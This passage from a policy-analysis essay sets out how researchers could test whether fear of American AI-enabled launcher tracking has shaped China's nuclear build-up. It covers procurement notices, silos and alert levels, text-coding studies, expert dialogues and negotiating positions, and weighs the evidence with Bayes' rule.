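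Even a secret document could be misleading. An office that wanted money for decoys might cite the threat from American AI because it knew that Xi favours "intelligent" forces, and officials might add AI to the reasons for a decision they had already made. A document dated before the decision would therefore be more convincing than one dated after it.

Outsiders can date construction from satellite images, but not the decision to build. The known dates already make AI an unlikely original reason for the build-up. Future events could provide a cleaner test. If the United States demonstrated software that followed trucks from orbit, while its interceptors and missiles stayed the same, and China changed its launcher programme within two years, missile defence would be a poor explanation for the change. Donald Trump's January 2025 order for a new missile shield offers a similar test of the missile-defence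 explanation. In both cases, China's response might take years to become visible, and other things would have changed by then.

American intelligence agencies may already have better evidence. Logan and Saunders suggest that government analysts could use classified data to rerun their comparison of China's possible aims. The analysts would have to add American AI as a separate factor, because the original study does not isolate it. Declassified results would help most if they described intercepted discussions or internal Chinese papers. An assessment based on the same public journal articles would add no new evidence, even if it had been classified. Any release could also be selective, because the government chooses what to declassify.

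Informed American opinion is a weaker substitute. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, by Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, summarises a December 2025 workshop at the Livermore laboratory. It reports that Chinese and Russian leaders appear to think they are still vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike. It links both countries' modernisation to American precision strike and missile defence, without mentioning AI there. This slightly favours the older explanations, but the participants were also inferring what leaders in Beijing believe.

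### Decoys and other purchases

Most measures against AI also work against ordinary surveillance. A tunnel hides a launcher from a human analyst as well as from software, and a good inflatable dummy can fool both. If the Rocket Force doubled its number of tunnels and dummies, that would show that it feared its launchers being found, but not whether it feared AI in particular.

It would be more telling if China bought something that could fool software but not people. For example, a painted pattern might make recognition software classify a missile launcher as a crane, though a person would still see a launcher. A contract to test camouflage nets against copies of American-style software would also be informative. So would equipment designed to mislead a program trained on a launcher's routine by imitating its radio traffic, although this might fool human analysts too.

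Researchers can look for such purchases in the PLA's public procurement notices. In the largest recent effort, *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), CSET researchers examined thousands of requests from the previous three years. The PLA was seeking AI to pilot uncrewed vehicles, track ships, identify targets and detect intrusions into its networks. Nearly all the examples are of AI for the PLA's own use, and none is a device for hiding nuclear launchers. The essay warns that armed forces may spread false signals or disrupt commercial satellite imagery to confuse an opponent's AI, but it presents this as a general danger, not as something the PLA has ordered.

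A study of this question would collect every notice for decoys, camouflage and signal deception and record whether the specification mentions recognition software. It would then compare nuclear missile bases with units that have no nuclear role, such as tank brigades, because the war in Ukraine has given every army reason to worry about drones that recognise targets. If 30 percent of the missile bases' notices mentioned recognition software and only 10 percent of the tank brigades' did, the nuclear units would seem to have a separate concern. If the figures were 12 and 10 percent, the missile bases would probably be following the rest of the PLA.

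Procurement notices have serious limits as evidence. Three years of them cannot show what leaders believed in 2015–16. A notice is a request and may never lead to a delivery. The PLA probably orders its most sensitive nuclear equipment in secret, so finding no such decoys in public notices would mean little. The PLA could also plant a notice for foreigners to find.

### Silos, launchers and alert levels

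Anyone with commercial satellite images can count silos, but judging how many contain missiles is mostly a job for intelligence agencies. If China filled the empty ones, that would be consistent with all three explanations.

Fiona Cunningham, writing for the Arms Control Association, asks why China's Rocket Force returned to silos after nearly three decades of moving away from them. It may have lost confidence that mobile launchers would survive, but it may also have had trouble with their mobility, communications or cost. Silos also let crews prepare missiles for launch without being seen. Of these reasons, only doubt about the launchers' survival has much to do with AI.

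If AI were the main worry, China might stop building mobile ICBMs but keep filling silos, or it might design a smaller launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry. It has not visibly done either. Even if it did, the evidence would be ambiguous, because production may stop when a factory finishes its order, and the Soviet Union wanted a disguised launcher long before modern AI. Cancelling the new Type 096 submarine would be just as ambiguous, because the navy might have found it too noisy or too expensive.

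American intelligence agencies can observe some of China's alert practices through satellites and intercepted communications, while other researchers depend on what governments and the Chinese press disclose. The publicly known drills and warning sensors do not show which explanation is right. Cunningham points out that because a warning system takes so long to build, China may have decided on launch on warning or may only be keeping the option open.

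Higher alert was also attractive before AI, because it would have made Chinese retaliation more likely to succeed. Cunningham cites a Chinese scholar's estimate that in 2010 China had a 38 percent chance of successfully retaliating against the continental United States at its day-to-day alert level and a 90 percent chance at full alert.

An order for launchers to fire on warning even after reaching their hiding places would be more revealing. Commanders might give it because they no longer trusted hiding, or only because they feared an attack would cut crews off from Beijing. The order would therefore be stronger evidence of distrust in hiding if crews had reliable backup communications. The 2021 launch exercise is the nearest public example.

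### How much each sign should count

The claim to test is that fear of American AI has affected China's nuclear posture, whether as a main cause or by adding to older fears. An analyst can compare these signs using Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

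| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting at 50% | Belief, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers about American AI | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 12% |
| Nuclear units buy decoys that fool only software | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| A leadership directive that changes forces because of American AI | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% | 63% |

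The papers barely change the analyst's mind. The analyst is much less likely to find the directive, but finding it would be very surprising if the claim were false. It would take about 16 separate bodies of literature, each as informative as the first, to provide as much evidence as one directive.

Failing to find a directive is much weaker evidence than finding one. With these figures, it lowers an analyst's estimate only from 50 to 42 percent.

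The most important number in the table is the 2 percent probability of finding such a directive if the claim is false. If Chinese officials often blamed American AI for decisions they had made on other grounds, that probability might be 10 percent. Finding the directive would then raise a 50 percent belief in the claim to 75 percent instead of 94. Historians could estimate this probability by checking how often later evidence contradicted the reasons stated in earlier Chinese directives, if they had access to the archives.

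A directive would also be weak evidence for distinguishing a main cause from an amplifier. Suppose the analyst starts at 25 percent for main cause, 25 percent for amplifier and 50 percent for no part, and puts the chance of finding a directive at 40, 20 and 2 percent in those three cases. After finding one, the analyst should put about 63 percent on main cause, 31 percent on amplifier and 6 percent on no part. The analyst would then be about 94 percent sure that AI mattered, but there would still be almost one chance in three that it only made older fears worse. Reducing that chance would take a document with numbers, such as the planning paper with two silo totals.

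### Repeating the 2018 text study

A new version of Saalman's review could measure Chinese fears more carefully if its authors fixed the coding scheme, meaning the list of things to record about each text and the rules for recording them, before they read anything. For each text they would record:

- which threat to China's nuclear forces it describes, with missile defence, precision strike, satellites and AI as separate entries;
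- whether the AI is American or Chinese;
- whether the author worries more about missed attacks or false alarms;
- what change to China's forces the author recommends, and whether the argument cites a foreign source.

The comparison topics matter as much as the AI entries. Suppose the share of articles on nuclear survival that mention AI rose from 2 percent in 2014 to 40 percent in 2026. If the share of articles on military logistics that mention AI rose from 2 to 38 percent over the same period, the increase would mostly reflect AI's general popularity as a topic rather than a growing fear. If 70 percent of the nuclear articles still discussed missile defence in 2026, including most of those that mentioned AI, the result would favour the idea that AI adds to an older fear.

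The percentage of articles on which two coders agree is a poor measure of reliability when a topic is rare. If each coder finds an AI threat in 10 percent of the articles, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Agreement on 90 percent is therefore only 44 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a measure called Cohen's kappa. With a result that low, the researchers would have to tighten their definitions and start again.

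This study would be inexpensive, and anyone with access to Chinese journal databases could do it. It would give good evidence on premise 2, but it could bear on premise 4 only through the articles' dates and recommendations. For example, if a Rocket Force engineer asked for silos in a 2018 article because software would soon recognise mobile launchers, that article would be stronger evidence than many general articles on AI and stability.

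### Interviews and unofficial dialogues

Researchers can also put the question to Chinese experts. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, took former senior US officials to Beijing on 9–10 November for its third dialogue with Chinese experts and former officials on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use (NTI, 2026). They compared views on the new risks that AI might bring. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the meeting could show what informed people think but not what the Chinese government has decided. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016) notes that American and Chinese nuclear experts meet regularly but that their exchanges are often "difficult and inefficient", partly because the two countries think about nuclear weapons differently.

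Tong Zhao examines those differences in a newer paper, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), and thinks the nuclear relationship suffers from widening gaps in perception. He explains that mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. American strategy looks aggressive to them by that standard. American debates about disarming an opponent have strengthened this view, as has the official aim of "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm from an enemy's retaliation. Washington regards damage limitation as sensible and denies that it plans to fight and win a nuclear war.

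A dialogue could use this disagreement to find out what Chinese experts fear about AI. Software that finds launchers is a tool for damage limitation, so an American participant could ask the Chinese experts whether it would still worry them if Washington credibly gave up that aim. Experts who said yes would be afraid of the capability itself, while those who said no would be worried mainly about American strategy, with AI as one more means of carrying it out. Zhao's introduction names missile defence and outer space among the areas of dispute, but not AI, which suggests that a Chinese expert might raise those subjects first if nobody mentioned AI.

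Interviewers should ask an open question about threats to China's deterrent before anyone mentions AI, and record what comes up first. They would also learn more by asking retired Rocket Force officers what changed in their units, and when, than by asking what the officers fear. If an officer remembered being told in 2019 to practise hiding from software, for example, others might be able to confirm it. But officers who are free to talk to foreigners may not be typical, and those who know current plans are the least free to talk. NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) says progress needs sustained dialogue that includes military experts as well as diplomats.

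### What China asks for in talks

A government's demands can reveal its priorities, and AI may give the United States and China more to negotiate over. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than those on other AI or nuclear issues. AI changes quickly, but the paper argues that this matters less than how slowly armed forces adopt it. The paper's project will look for measures that Beijing might accept. A record of which measures Chinese officials accepted, rejected or tried to rewrite would be useful evidence about their fears.

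Some agreements would provide very little evidence. The paper notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. China gives up nothing by opposing a system it does not want, so its support for human control fits every column of the table.

So far, China's public requests have mostly been for dialogue and general commitments on AI. After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the Chinese account said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. The American account was more specific, describing a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's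 AI.

According to AsiaOne, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a hotline for AI incidents. These measures would not stop American software from searching satellite images for mobile launchers, with an analyst approving each result.

A request to limit that search would be harder for Washington to grant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 60 American specialists, who thought the risks of AI in surveillance could be reduced without giving up its usefulness.

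Chinese negotiators may also voice fears strategically. They might exaggerate the danger from American AI to win restraint or to excuse the build-up. They could also cite that danger to argue against American chip controls, since China already says that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Or they might play down their fears to protect China's deterrent. In 2024 Zhao said Chinese officials consistently maintained that political relations had to stabilize before the two countries took up nuclear issues. That could be a sincere priority, a way to avoid talks, or both.

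Fear is harder to fake when showing it requires a real concession. Suppose a frightened Chinese government would give up 60 loaded silos for a limit on American tracking, while one that is not worried would give up only five. If Washington offers the limit in return for China leaving 30 silos empty, the frightened government should accept and the other should refuse. The test fails if China never planned to fill those silos, because it would then accept the deal even without fear.

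A refusal would be ambiguous too, because China could hardly check a promise about American software, and even a very frightened government might see no point in making concessions to get one. Logan and Saunders also expect China to resist agreements that limit its efforts to make its forces survivable. Limits on things that can be counted, such as radar satellites or interceptors, would be a better test.

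American negotiators could offer China a choice between a limit on interceptors and a limit on radar satellites able to track vehicles. Even if China exaggerated both dangers, it would still have to choose one limit. If it repeatedly chose the limit on interceptors, missile defence would probably be its greater worry. Choosing the limit on satellites would show that it feared for its mobile launchers, but not that it feared AI in particular, because the satellites would threaten the launchers to some extent even if human analysts read the images.
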